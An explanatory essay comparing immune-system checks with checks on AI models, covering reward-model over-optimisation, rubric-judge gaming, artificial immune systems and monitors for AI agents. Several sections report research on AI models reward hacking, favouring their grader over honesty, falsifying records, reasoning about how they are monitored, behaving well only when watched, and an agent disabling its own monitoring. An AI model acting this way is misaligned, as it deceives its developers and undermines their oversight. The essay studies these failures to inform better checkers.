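Immunologists call this process cancer immunoediting and divide it into three phases. In elimination, immune cells find and destroy abnormal cells before they form a tumour. In equilibrium, some abnormal cells survive and keep mutating, but the immune system stops them from spreading, sometimes for years. In escape, cells that the immune system can no longer recognise or kill grow into a tumour. Dunn, Old and Schreiber (2004) write in a review that the immune system protects against tumours but can also promote their growth by selecting the ones it recognises least well.

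For years, most researchers doubted that elimination happened, because nude mice, which have no thymus, developed no more tumours than normal mice. But nude mice turned out to have some working T cells. In *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001), Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues therefore used mice with no T cells or B cells (the cells that make antibodies). When injected with a cancer-causing chemical, these mice developed tumours more often than normal mice did.

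The researchers then transplanted tumours from both groups into healthy mice, which rejected 8 of the 20 tumours from mice without T and B cells but none of the 17 from normal mice. The tumours from normal mice had grown under immune attack, which had presumably already removed the cells that were easiest to recognise.

Lim, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-presentation of dead cell-associated antigens shapes the neoantigenic landscape of tumor immunity*, ran a similar test and found a smaller difference. Healthy mice controlled or rejected 13 of 19 tumour lines (68%) taken from mice without T and B cells, and 11 of 26 (42%) taken from normal mice. With so few tumours, the difference was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. The two experiments used different strains of mice, so their rejection rates are hard to compare, but the 2026 results suggest that immunoediting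 often leaves a tumour recognisable to the immune system.

Lim and colleagues also studied mice that lacked only DNGR-1, a receptor that helps immune cells display material from dead cells. The receptor binds to actin, part of a cell's internal skeleton. Tumours from these mice had about as many recognisable mutations overall as tumours from normal mice, but more of them were in proteins that attach to actin. Normal mice seem to have removed the cells with those mutations, so their tumours mainly lost the mutations that DNGR-1 helps the immune system detect.

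Human tumours can also escape by displaying fewer peptides. In 2017, Nicholas McGranahan and colleagues found that about 40% of early-stage non-small-cell lung cancers had lost one parent's version of some of the genes for MHC, the molecules that display peptides to T cells. In 2016, Jesse Zaretsky and colleagues examined four people whose melanomas had returned after first responding to a drug that blocks PD-1. One tumour had lost a protein that MHC needs to reach the cell surface. Two others had lost the ability to respond normally to a signal called interferon gamma. Schreiber explains in Washington University's *FOUR KEY FINDINGS* that this signal makes tumour cells more visible to the immune system.

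A tumour cell that displays no MHC faces a different checker, the natural killer cell. Natural killer cells are another type of white blood cell, and they tend to attack cells with too little MHC. A tumour cell that loses only some of its MHC may escape both checkers.

### A virus that infects the checker

HIV changes quickly enough to escape many immune responses. The enzyme that copies its genes does not proofread and makes roughly one error per 30,000 letters, so about one new copy in three has a mutation. In an untreated person, the virus infects so many cells that every possible single-letter change probably arises daily.

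HIV also damages the immune system directly. It mainly infects helper T cells, which coordinate killer T cells and antibody production. Without treatment, the number of helper T cells in the blood usually falls over about ten years, until the body can no longer control infections that healthy people barely notice. In 2002, Daniel Douek and colleagues found that the virus is more likely to infect helper T cells that recognise HIV than other helper T cells. A strong immune response therefore gives the virus more cells to infect.

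The closest equivalent in software is an AI agent that disables its own monitoring. A developer can make this much harder by running the checker on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. Helper T cells can't be isolated this way because they have to circulate through the same body as the virus.

### Why don't hosts get rid of parasites?

Nearly all forms of cellular life have genetic parasites, such as viruses and pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* that a parasite-free state cannot last.

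They imagine a simple molecule that carries instructions for making a copying enzyme, plus a short tag that the enzyme recognises. If a copying error deletes the instructions but leaves the tag, the result is a parasite that relies on enzymes made by other molecules and is copied faster because it is shorter. Something like this happened in the 1960s, when Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied viral RNA with a copying enzyme in a test tube. The RNA no longer needed most of its genes, and over many rounds of copying it shrank drastically.

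The only complete protection would be an enzyme that checked the whole molecule before copying it. But this checking slows reproduction and has no benefit while there are no parasites. Molecules that check less would then take over, and parasites could return.

Part of the argument relies on a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. The minimum per bit is tiny, less than a tenth of the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its main fuel. The practical drawbacks of defence are more convincing. Strong defences can attack the host, and in bacteria they can block the transfer of useful genes between cells. Koonin and colleagues cite evidence that defence genes are on average a net burden to microbes, which lose them more often than other kinds of genes.

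AI checkers also use computing power and can raise false alarms whenever they run, though they may help only during a rare attack. But a developer, unlike evolution, can choose to put a defence in place before it is needed.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a checker that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If training continues for too long, the language model starts to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

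Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting large numbers of human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

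One method was to generate many answers and pick the one that the small reward model scored highest. If d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, then

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the reward model's mistakes take over. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes from picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a quarter less improvement. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the true score followed a similar curve:

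true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the decline is that optimisation leads to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model does not explain the decline, because under simple assumptions about the noise it would only slow the improvement.

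*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs even when developers train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Many developers now train language models using another language model as a judge, which scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models this way and had a stronger judge score their answers to new questions. On medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A training judge that was too generous by a constant amount would not explain why its scores rose while the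 stronger judge's fell.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the apparent progress was false. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and checked how many of these a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits the panel rejected |
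|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted the right general topic in place of the specific point.

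A stronger judge could not make up for a poor rubric, either. After training with the strong judge, models that graded answers with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. The checker applied its reference, the rubric, fairly well, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

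### Models that come to favour their grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader looks like one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

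The researchers then gave the models a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

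The documents may have affected behaviour in other ways, such as by drawing the early version's attention to honesty in general. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding tests about harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to please a particular party, the method also correctly identified that party.

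### Changing the checker

The immune system can make new detectors during an infection. When B cells recognise a virus, they multiply and mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than other genes normally mutate. The B cells whose antibodies bind best then multiply further. Over a few weeks this can greatly improve the antibodies, so the checker and the virus adapt to each other. But HIV often stays ahead. In 2003, Douglas Richman and colleagues found that patients' antibodies could usually block the viruses the patients had carried months earlier, but not the ones they carried at the time.

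AI developers can similarly retrain a reward model on the answers that the language model has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the true score by

β × d × ln k

Going from one round to ten would therefore help as much as going from ten to a hundred. They derived this from their curve but did not test it, and the derivation assumes that each new reward model is as hard to exploit as the last.

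An option that takes fewer resources is to vary what the checker rewards. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. On science questions, ignoring half the criteria reduced the largest model's decline from 21.5 points to 16.4. This slowed the over-optimisation but did not stop it. The method also works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by ignoring similar criteria together.

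Other researchers have tried repairing the rubric before training starts (*RubricArmor*, 2026) or basing a model's reward on several judges and how much they disagree (*Judging the Judges*, 2026). Several judges protect less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

Developers can also keep a checker out of training. The stronger judges in the two rubric experiments could reveal the false progress because training never rewarded the models for scoring well with them. The immune system has little equivalent to this. It detects abnormal cells mainly to kill them, and killing them selects for the cells it misses.

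A checker kept out of training can still lose its value. If developers repeatedly discard models that fail its test and release one that passes, they are selecting for faults that the test misses. They can slow this by using the checker rarely and keeping another in reserve.

### Many copies with one weakness

People differ in their immune genes, which limits how far a virus can spread by escaping one person's defences. Researchers have catalogued tens of thousands of versions of the human MHC genes, and different versions display different peptides. A mutation that hides HIV from one person's T cells may be useless or even harmful to the virus in another person. In 2009, Yuka Kawashima and colleagues compared HIV in several populations and found that mutations that help the virus escape a particular MHC version were more common where more people had that version.

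Variety does not help if a parasite can disable the part that varies. Tasmanian devils can catch a facial cancer from one another through bites, and in 2013 Hannah Siddle and colleagues found that the cancer cells display hardly any MHC. Biologists had first thought that the cancer spread because the devils' MHC genes were too similar for their immune systems to recognise another devil's cells as foreign, but devils can reject skin grafts from one another.

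AI systems have much less variety than people. Copies of a model are identical, so an attack that gets past one copy of a checker will usually get past every other copy with the same settings. If a thousand companies use the same checker, an attacker needs to find only one weakness to reach them all. If their checkers had different weaknesses, the average miss rate could be just as high, but each successful attack would reach fewer companies.

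Uniformity also has an advantage. A developer who finds a weakness can correct every copy within hours, as long as users access the model through the developer's servers, whereas nobody can give the whole human population new immune genes.

### Blind variation and deliberate evasion

Mutations in tumours and viruses arise without regard to whether they will help. Nearly all of them are useless for escape, so a tumour needs a huge number of cells to produce one that works. Over-optimisation can also happen without foresight, because training reinforces whatever happens to score well. Gao and colleagues noted that the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

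More recent models do reason about their checkers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI's alignment research blog, March 2026) reports that as training went on, o3 wrote more about how it might be graded or monitored. In one test, it considered whether hidden checks would catch it after it had got around a requirement. The increase also occurred in tests where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning was not the only cause.

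A model that can reason about its checker may find a weakness without thousands of failed attempts. It may also behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, which would make the checker's miss rate in a test a poor guide to its miss rate in use. A tumour, by contrast, doesn't grow differently because a doctor is taking a biopsy. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training rather than with a prompt instruction, partly because a capable model might recognise the instruction as a test.

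A model can, however, reason about its checker without evading it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found such reasoning alongside both good and bad behaviour, and the models were sometimes wrong about what the grader would reward. The reasoning was also rare in ordinary use. Confirmed examples appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations.

It is hard to tell whether safety training removes the habit. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, 54.9% of responses late in the earlier training included written reasoning about oversight or grading, compared with 2.7% in the released model. Falsification and other misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet say whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the checker. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*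 (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can hide a fault without removing it.

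## Have checkers copied from biology beaten plain engineering?

Because people's immune genes differ, a virus that escapes one person's defences may not escape another's. In the early 1990s Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist, and Alan Perelson, an immunologist, tried to give computers the same advantage by having each machine make its own random detectors. Their program was an early *artificial immune system*, software whose detection method is modelled on the immune system. Researchers have compared such software with ordinary methods for longer than they have tested any other checker copied from biology.

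### Making detectors at random

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, call their method negative selection, after the test in the thymus that removes T cells which bind to the body's own peptides. It works as follows:

1. Cut the data to be protected into short strings of equal length.
2. Make a random string of the same length.
3. Compare it with every protected string. Discard it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keep it as a detector.
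4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. Keep comparing the detectors with the data. A match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. In the paper's example, r is 2 and the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The random string 1000 fails the test because its last three digits agree with those of 0000, and 1100 fails because its last two do. But 1101 matches no protected string, so it becomes a detector.

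Suppose a virus changes 0011 to 0001. The last two digits agree with those of 1101, so the program raises an alarm. If the virus instead changes 0000 to 1000, the program raises no alarm. The program can't add a different detector, because 1101 is the only one of the sixteen possible strings that passes the test. This detector catches eight of the twelve unfamiliar strings and misses the other four. A program that kept a list of the four protected strings would catch all twelve.

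In one test by Forrest and Perelson's group, a set of 100 detectors missed a change to a single instruction in a program 24% of the time. The group relied on differences between machines to make up for such misses. Five independent sets would all miss the change only 0.08% of the time (0.24⁵).

That calculation assumes that the sets fail independently. But some blind spots, like 1000 in the example, are the same on every computer that cuts up the data the same way. Forrest and colleagues recognised that a virus built from pieces of the protected program could escape detection, and suggested using a different string length on each computer. They compared this with the way different people's MHC molecules display different peptides.

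The method can also take a lot of computing. If D is the number of detectors wanted, m the chance that two random strings match and S the number of protected strings, then

random strings to try = D / (1 − m)^S

If a detector matches any 32-bit string that agrees with it in at least 8 consecutive positions, two random strings match about 5% of the time. A usable detector must match none of the protected strings, so random candidates fail more often as the protected data grows. Finding 46 detectors takes about 69 tries with 8 strings to protect, but about 34,000 with 128, which is only 512 bytes of data. Requiring a longer run of agreement makes detectors easier to find, but each one then matches fewer strings.

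In a test on a real virus, the method used ten detectors and caught the infection of a small program in all 100 trials, although the test was easy because the virus added 300 bytes to the file. Programmers already had a simpler method, the checksum, which is a short number calculated from a file. Comparing it with a stored copy reveals almost any change and takes very little computing. Forrest and her co-authors acknowledged such methods and said that showing their own to be practical remained an open problem.

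### Why security researchers wanted an immune system

A checksum works only for data that should stay the same. Network traffic changes all the time, so there is no original to compare it with, and the analogy with the immune system looks more useful.

*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) argued for modeling computer security on the immune system. Traditional security assumed that people could write a correct policy, implement it without errors and configure every machine properly, but they do none of these reliably, and the machines keep changing. The immune system also has unreliable parts and makes mistakes, yet it keeps most people alive for decades. It has no central controller to attack, and it can respond to threats it has never encountered.

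They also warned that a designer who copies biology too closely may overlook a better non-biological solution, or may adopt the immune system's purpose along with its methods. The immune system evolved to help the body survive, not to keep secrets, which is a large part of computer security.

### A test on network traffic

Forrest's group had some success with negative selection on networks, describing each connection only by the two computers involved and the service they used. This description cannot reveal an attack within an otherwise normal connection. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, therefore tried a much fuller description, with 33 fields such as the duration of a connection and the number of packets sent.

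Their data came from 15 to 20 minutes of traffic on a real network, plus recordings made during four simulated attacks. They chose 192 normal connections to outside mail servers, used 154 to make detectors, and kept 38 to measure false alarms.

Kim and Bentley first set r to 4. The standard formula predicted that fewer than 1,000 random tries would produce enough detectors to catch 80% of intrusions, but the program found none in a day of computing. They then raised r to 9, which let the program find a detector about every 70 seconds, and stopped it at 1,000 detectors. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

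| Detectors | Caught in the four attack recordings | False alarms on normal connections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9–11% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 13–15% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 14–16% | 12.6% |

Kim and Bentley found that their detectors barely distinguished attacks from ordinary email traffic. They calculated that catching 80% of intrusions would require 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would take 1,429 years to make.

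That famous estimate is unreliable, because the same formula predicts that 1,000 detectors would catch about one intrusion in 400,000, and they caught about one in seven. The table is stronger evidence against the method. Doubling the detectors from 500 to 1,000 raised the detection rates by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 1.6. A faster computer would have made more detectors, but they might have flagged normal traffic as readily as intrusions.

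The data may partly explain the poor results. Recordings made during an attack probably contain ordinary connections too, and a detector would be right to ignore those. The false-alarm rate is also based on only 38 connections. But false alarms on one normal connection in eight are far too many for practical use, so a more precise figure would hardly matter.

Computer scientists have since found ways to get the same results as a complete set of detectors without generating each one. This solves much of the computing problem for simple matching rules like Forrest's, but it doesn't reduce the blind spots or the false alarms.

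### Comparisons with standard statistics

Later versions of negative selection represented each connection as a point in space, with one dimension for each field. Each detector was a sphere that grew from a random point until it touched a normal connection. Any connection inside a sphere counted as an attack.

*A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) tested this version on 20 samples from a well-known network dataset. Each sample had 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks. At its best setting, negative selection caught 2.66% of the attacks, with no false alarms.

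The program did so badly because it stopped too early. It stopped once it estimated that its spheres covered 99% of the space, which took fewer than two spheres on average. But most attacks look much more like normal traffic than like a random point in the space, so they fell in the small part that the spheres left uncovered.

The researchers also tried the opposite approach, which stores the normal connections and flags anything that differs from all of them. It caught every attack with no false alarms. This result isn't a fair guide, because the normal connections in the test were the same ones the program had stored, so it could not have raised a false alarm. On new traffic it might have raised many, since at the settings used a connection had to be almost identical to a stored one to pass. A standard statistical method, which estimates how common each kind of connection is, also had a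 high detection rate and few false alarms.

*Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) found that the version of negative selection with spheres needed examples of attacks as well as normal traffic to be accurate. The main attraction of negative selection had been that it could learn from normal traffic alone and still catch attacks nobody had seen before. The method of storing normal connections also needed attack examples, but the one-class support vector machine, a statistical method that draws a boundary around normal examples, did not. A third paper from the same group, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005), concluded that designers had copied the immune principle too naively and that it did not suit network security.

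Supporters of artificial immune systems can reply that these programs copied the wrong part of the immune system, as Kim and Bentley concluded from their own results. They argued that in the body, negative selection only removes dangerous detectors. Good detectors come from clonal selection, the process by which B cells improve their antibodies during an infection. A program should therefore improve its detectors by clonal selection and use negative selection as a filter. Kim and Bentley reported that this worked much better in their later research.

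The argument fits the biology well. The immune system also begins with far more variety than Kim and Bentley's 1,000 detectors. But even without the biology, an engineer would probably build a filter that tests new detectors on normal examples and discards those that raise false alarms. In *Learning from the Immune System*, a recent look back at the 1994 paper, Somayaji calls it foundational both for the research it inspired and for showing how much remains to be done.

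### Immune systems for AI agents

The idea has returned with AI agents, which read untrusted text and can take harmful actions if someone hijacks them. Most of the new proposals are designs with few results so far.

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, draw twelve design principles from immunology and computer security. The most distinctive is strategic diversity, which means that developers should not use the same kind of method to train good behaviour into a model and to check whether the training worked. In their analogy, a cleaner turns on the ceiling light, which sends most of the insects in a room under the sofa, and then removes the rest. A health inspector who relies on the same light will miss the insects under the sofa and conclude that the room is clean.

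This advice is sensible and fits the evidence that training a model against a checker teaches it to exploit the checker. But the paper reports no experiments. It cites earlier studies in which researchers found hidden faults by both testing a model's behaviour and examining its internal activity, but none of those studies tested whether ideas from immunology had helped. The paper's comparison also lists an example from computer security beside every example from the immune system, so a designer could have reached all twelve principles without any biology.

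*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) takes the analogy much further. Its design has six layers. The bottom layer is secure hardware, and the top layer is a network of agents that share defences. An "agent virus" is an attack on an agent's reasoning, memory, tools or communication with other agents. A "vaccine" is a rule, or a small change to the model, that blocks a particular attack.

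Before an agent adopts a vaccine, a "thymus simulator" tries it on a collection of harmless actions:

autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked / harmless actions tested

The simulator rejects the vaccine if this rate is above a limit, typically between 1% and 5%. This uses negative selection as a filter, as Kim and Bentley recommended. The limit is generous. If an agent takes 300 harmless actions in a day, a 1% rate would block three of them and a 5% rate would block fifteen. Even 1% is more than twice the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode on real traffic.

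Much of this immune system also sits inside the agent's reasoning loop. Shen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an outside filter may not detect that someone has changed the agent's goal. But this placement makes the checker less separate from the generator, and an attacker who takes over the agent's reasoning might take over its defences too. The lower layers reduce this risk by isolating some operations before the agent reasons about them. The design is a blueprint, and Shen and colleagues say they have not yet run large-scale experiments, so there is no miss rate to compare with its target for false alarms.

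*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) matches parts of cells with parts of AI agents and describes Operon, a software framework built on those matches. For example, chaperone proteins help other proteins fold correctly, and Operon's "chaperone" repairs badly formatted output. Most of the paper develops mathematics for describing both kinds of system in the same terms. A shared description can help a designer organise a program, but it cannot show that the program works better than a simpler one.

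The paper does include some tests on artificial data. In one, a program that reported the specific error to the generator recovered 99.6% of malformed outputs, compared with 68% for a program that only asked it to try again. This is good evidence that specific error messages help, but programmers have long used them without drawing on biology. In another test, an immune-style detector caught all the compromised agents, with false alarms on 0.4% of healthy ones. But the agents were simulated, and the test made the compromised ones abnormal in the features that the detector measured.

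### Testing the biological parts against simpler ones

*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026), an earlier paper by the same author, compares parts of Operon with simpler alternatives and with versions without the biological part. Few papers in this field attempt such a comparison. Banu built the framework and also chose the alternatives, so that choice needs a close look.

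The clearest success was a repair mechanism named after DNA repair. It saves a copy of an agent's settings, compares the current settings with the copy, and restores any that have changed. In each of three runs, Banu introduced four corruptions in the middle of a task, and the mechanism found and repaired all four. The other versions repaired none, but they had no way to check the settings. The test shows that checking against a stored copy is better than not checking. Computer operators were already doing that with checksums and backups, and the result doesn't depend on the mechanism's resemblance to DNA repair.

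The immune-style detector did much worse on a real language model than on simulated agents. Banu trained it on ten normal answers from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. He then gave the model five ordinary prompts and five manipulative ones, three times each. The detector caught 3 of the 15 manipulative trials (20%) and raised no false alarms on the 15 ordinary ones.

With so few trials, a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary prompts would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarm. The manipulative prompts were also mild, demanding answers in capital letters or in a particular data format, as many honest users do. In the detector's favour, the test left out part of what it is designed to do. The detector follows a version of the two-signal rule for T cells, and one of its second signals is a repeated anomaly, which a single prompt cannot supply.

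In two other comparisons in the paper, the biological version had features that the simple one lacked. One comparison tested how systems manage a limited budget, such as computing time. During sudden bursts of demand, a system modelled on how cells save energy served all the critical tasks, while a plain counter served 39.8%. But the counter ignored priorities, and its budget didn't refill over time. The biological system also served every critical task without its more elaborate biological controller.

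The second comparison concerned agents that get stuck. The simple program looked only at how similar an agent's successive messages were. The biology-based one also used a measure of the agent's uncertainty to tell an agent going in circles from one settling on an answer. It recognised 96% of cases where an agent was settling, compared with 40% for the simple program. The simple program did better on exact repetition, by 94% to 57%. An engineer could add the uncertainty measure to the simple program without drawing on biology.

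### Would a plain average have done as well?

Banu's most interesting result comes from quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a chemical and change their behaviour together once enough of it builds up. T cells may similarly wait for a quorum before attacking. In Banu's version, agents watch for signs that some of them have been hijacked. At each step, every agent adds a suspicion score between 0 and 1 to a shared pool. Scores lose half their value every five steps, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

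Banu simulated the scores, which averaged about 0.15 for healthy agents and about 0.8 for hijacked ones, with random variation around both. The table shows the share of time steps on which each method raised an alarm.

| Simulated group | Quorum sensing | Alarm if any agent's score exceeds 0.5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 agents hijacked | 87% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 20 agents hijacked | 75% | 100% | 0% |
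| 4 of 10 agents hijacked | 71% | 100% | 5% |
| None hijacked (false alarms) | 0% | 5–18% | 0% |

Of the three methods, only quorum sensing caught hijackings without raising false alarms. But majority voting could hardly have succeeded, because eight suspicious agents cannot outvote twelve healthy ones. Von Neumann's majority scheme likewise fails when most of the copies agree on a wrong answer.

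Banu did not test the obvious alternative of averaging the scores. A calculation from the published settings suggests this would have worked better. The average of 20 healthy scores is about 0.16, rising to about 0.41 with eight hijacked agents. Chance moves either average by only about 0.03, so an alarm set at 0.29 would be wrong on fewer than one step in 10,000, whether or not agents had been hijacked.

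Four hijacked agents are harder to detect, because the average rises only to about 0.29. An alarm set at 0.225 would then miss the hijacking on about 1.6% of steps and raise false alarms at about the same rate. Averaging over five successive steps brings both error rates below one in 10,000.

The same settings explain quorum sensing's misses. Each trial lasted 30 steps and began with an empty pool. With eight hijacked agents, the pool takes five steps to reach the threshold, so the alarm is on for 26 of the 30 steps, or 87%. With four, it takes eight or nine steps. Quorum sensing eventually detected both groups, but later than a plain average, which would have detected the larger group on the first step and the smaller one after five.

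The lack of false alarms also depends on the number of agents. Banu tested groups of up to 20, using a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the group's size. But the background suspicion from healthy agents rises in direct proportion to the group's size. In a group of 30 healthy agents, the pooled suspicion would pass the threshold after about 17 steps and keep the alarm on. Banu also derives a threshold that rises in proportion to the number of agents, which would prevent this.

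Quorum sensing as Banu programmed it is a running total that gives recent scores more weight. Engineers have used averages weighted this way to monitor factory output since the late 1950s. Copying bacteria led Banu to a sound method, but the method's advantage in the table comes from combining scores instead of votes.

All these figures depend on the assumption that high scores reveal hijacked agents. A real attacker could keep the scores low, which would defeat a plain average as easily as a quorum.

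### How often do biology and technology solve problems the same way?

In 2006 Julian Vincent, Olga Bogatyreva and colleagues tried to measure how much biology and technology have in common. They started from TRIZ, a method that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller developed by studying patents. TRIZ treats a technical problem as a conflict between two aims, such as making a beam strong and keeping it light. It then suggests principles, from a list of forty, that inventors have used to resolve similar conflicts. These principles include dividing an object into parts and preparing something in advance.

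Vincent and colleagues examined about 500 biological phenomena and identified some 2,500 conflicts that living things had resolved. They sorted these, and the conflicts from TRIZ, into a grid with six categories on each side: substance, structure, space, time, energy and information. Each cell held one list of principles from biology and one from technology, and the two sets of lists were about 12% similar.

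Engineers and living things differed most in their use of energy. At the scales where most technology operates, up to about a metre, engineers solved as many as 70% of problems by changing the amount or type of energy they used. Living things did so in only about 5% of cases, and relied much more on structure and information.

The exact figure of 12% depends on many judgements. The researchers decided which biological phenomena to include, what conflict each one resolved and which principle it illustrated, and another team might have decided differently. The principles came from patents, so they may describe biological solutions poorly. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much similarity chance would produce. If every list contained five of the forty principles, picked at random, two lists would share 12.5% of their entries on average.

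The comparison also doesn't show which solution works better when the two differ, and an average over so many kinds of problem is weak evidence about any one of them. To correct errors, cells compare a new DNA strand with the old one, and Banu's program compares an agent's settings with a saved copy, so biology and engineering use the same principle for that problem.

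## Should a designer copy what evolution settled for?

Cells and computers can both correct errors by comparing a copy with an original, but they have traditionally treated errors differently. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann observed that living things keep the effects of an error small and correct it at leisure, if at all. Engineers of his day instead built computers so that any fault would show up at once, then stopped the machine and replaced the faulty part.

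He gave the example of a nerve that signals blood pressure by firing faster or slower. This method is wasteful, but the redundancy makes it safer than the binary digits a computer uses. If a nerve expresses a number as a million pulses and one goes missing, the number is wrong by one part in a million. A computer needs only about 20 binary digits for the same number, but an error in the first digit changes it by about half a million.

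Von Neumann thought engineers made errors conspicuous because they understood their machines so poorly, and he called this "overcaution, generated by ignorance". An organism can work with some broken parts and tends to recover, but a computer that had begun to malfunction would probably get worse. Engineers couldn't tell a harmless fault from the start of a breakdown.

Engineers looked for a fault by testing half the machine, then half of whichever half had failed, and so on. They could find one bad part among a thousand this way in about ten tests. Several faults at once would defeat the method, so they had to find each fault before the next appeared.

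### Should an AI system's errors be conspicuous?

Developers understand today's language models even less well than von Neumann's colleagues understood their computers. When a model takes a harmful action, nobody can reliably tell whether it was an isolated slip or a sign of a wider fault. By von Neumann's reasoning, designers should make its errors conspicuous. But when errors are rare, most alarms are false, and people who have to deal with every alarm soon stop paying attention.

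A checker can limit the damage from an error without hiding it. It can block a harmful action, let the agent look for a safer route, and record the block so that someone can search the records for patterns. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar when it returns most blocks to the agent but brings in a human after three in a row.

Silent repair is more dangerous because the user sees only good results, even if the checker keeps correcting an agent that has started to delete the wrong files. The agent could get much worse before anyone noticed, and the first visible sign might be an error the checker missed.

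### Why evolution stops short of the best checker

Billions of years of evolution have not made all biological checks as good as they can be. Mutation rates vary more than 1,000-fold between species, so most species must copy their DNA less accurately than chemistry allows. *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* (Lynch et al., 2016) attributes this to what it calls the drift barrier.

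Genetic drift is the effect of luck on which gene variants spread, and it is stronger in small populations. Suppose each member of a species acquires an average of U new harmful mutations per generation, and a better copying enzyme would reduce that number by a fraction λ. In a species that reproduces without mixing genes, natural selection can reliably favour the better enzyme only if

λ × U > 1/N

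where N is the effective population size, a measure of how weak drift is. It is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals.

Selection favours an enzyme that would prevent 10% of harmful mutations only while the harmful mutation rate, U, is above a threshold that depends on the population size, N. The threshold is one in 10 million if N is 100 million, and one in 1,000 if N is 10,000. Below it, chance affects whether the enzyme spreads more than its benefit does. Mutations probably also damage a copying enzyme more often than they improve it, which pushes accuracy back down. Sexual reproduction further weakens selection for accuracy, because it soon separates the gene for an error-prone enzyme from the mutations that the enzyme caused.

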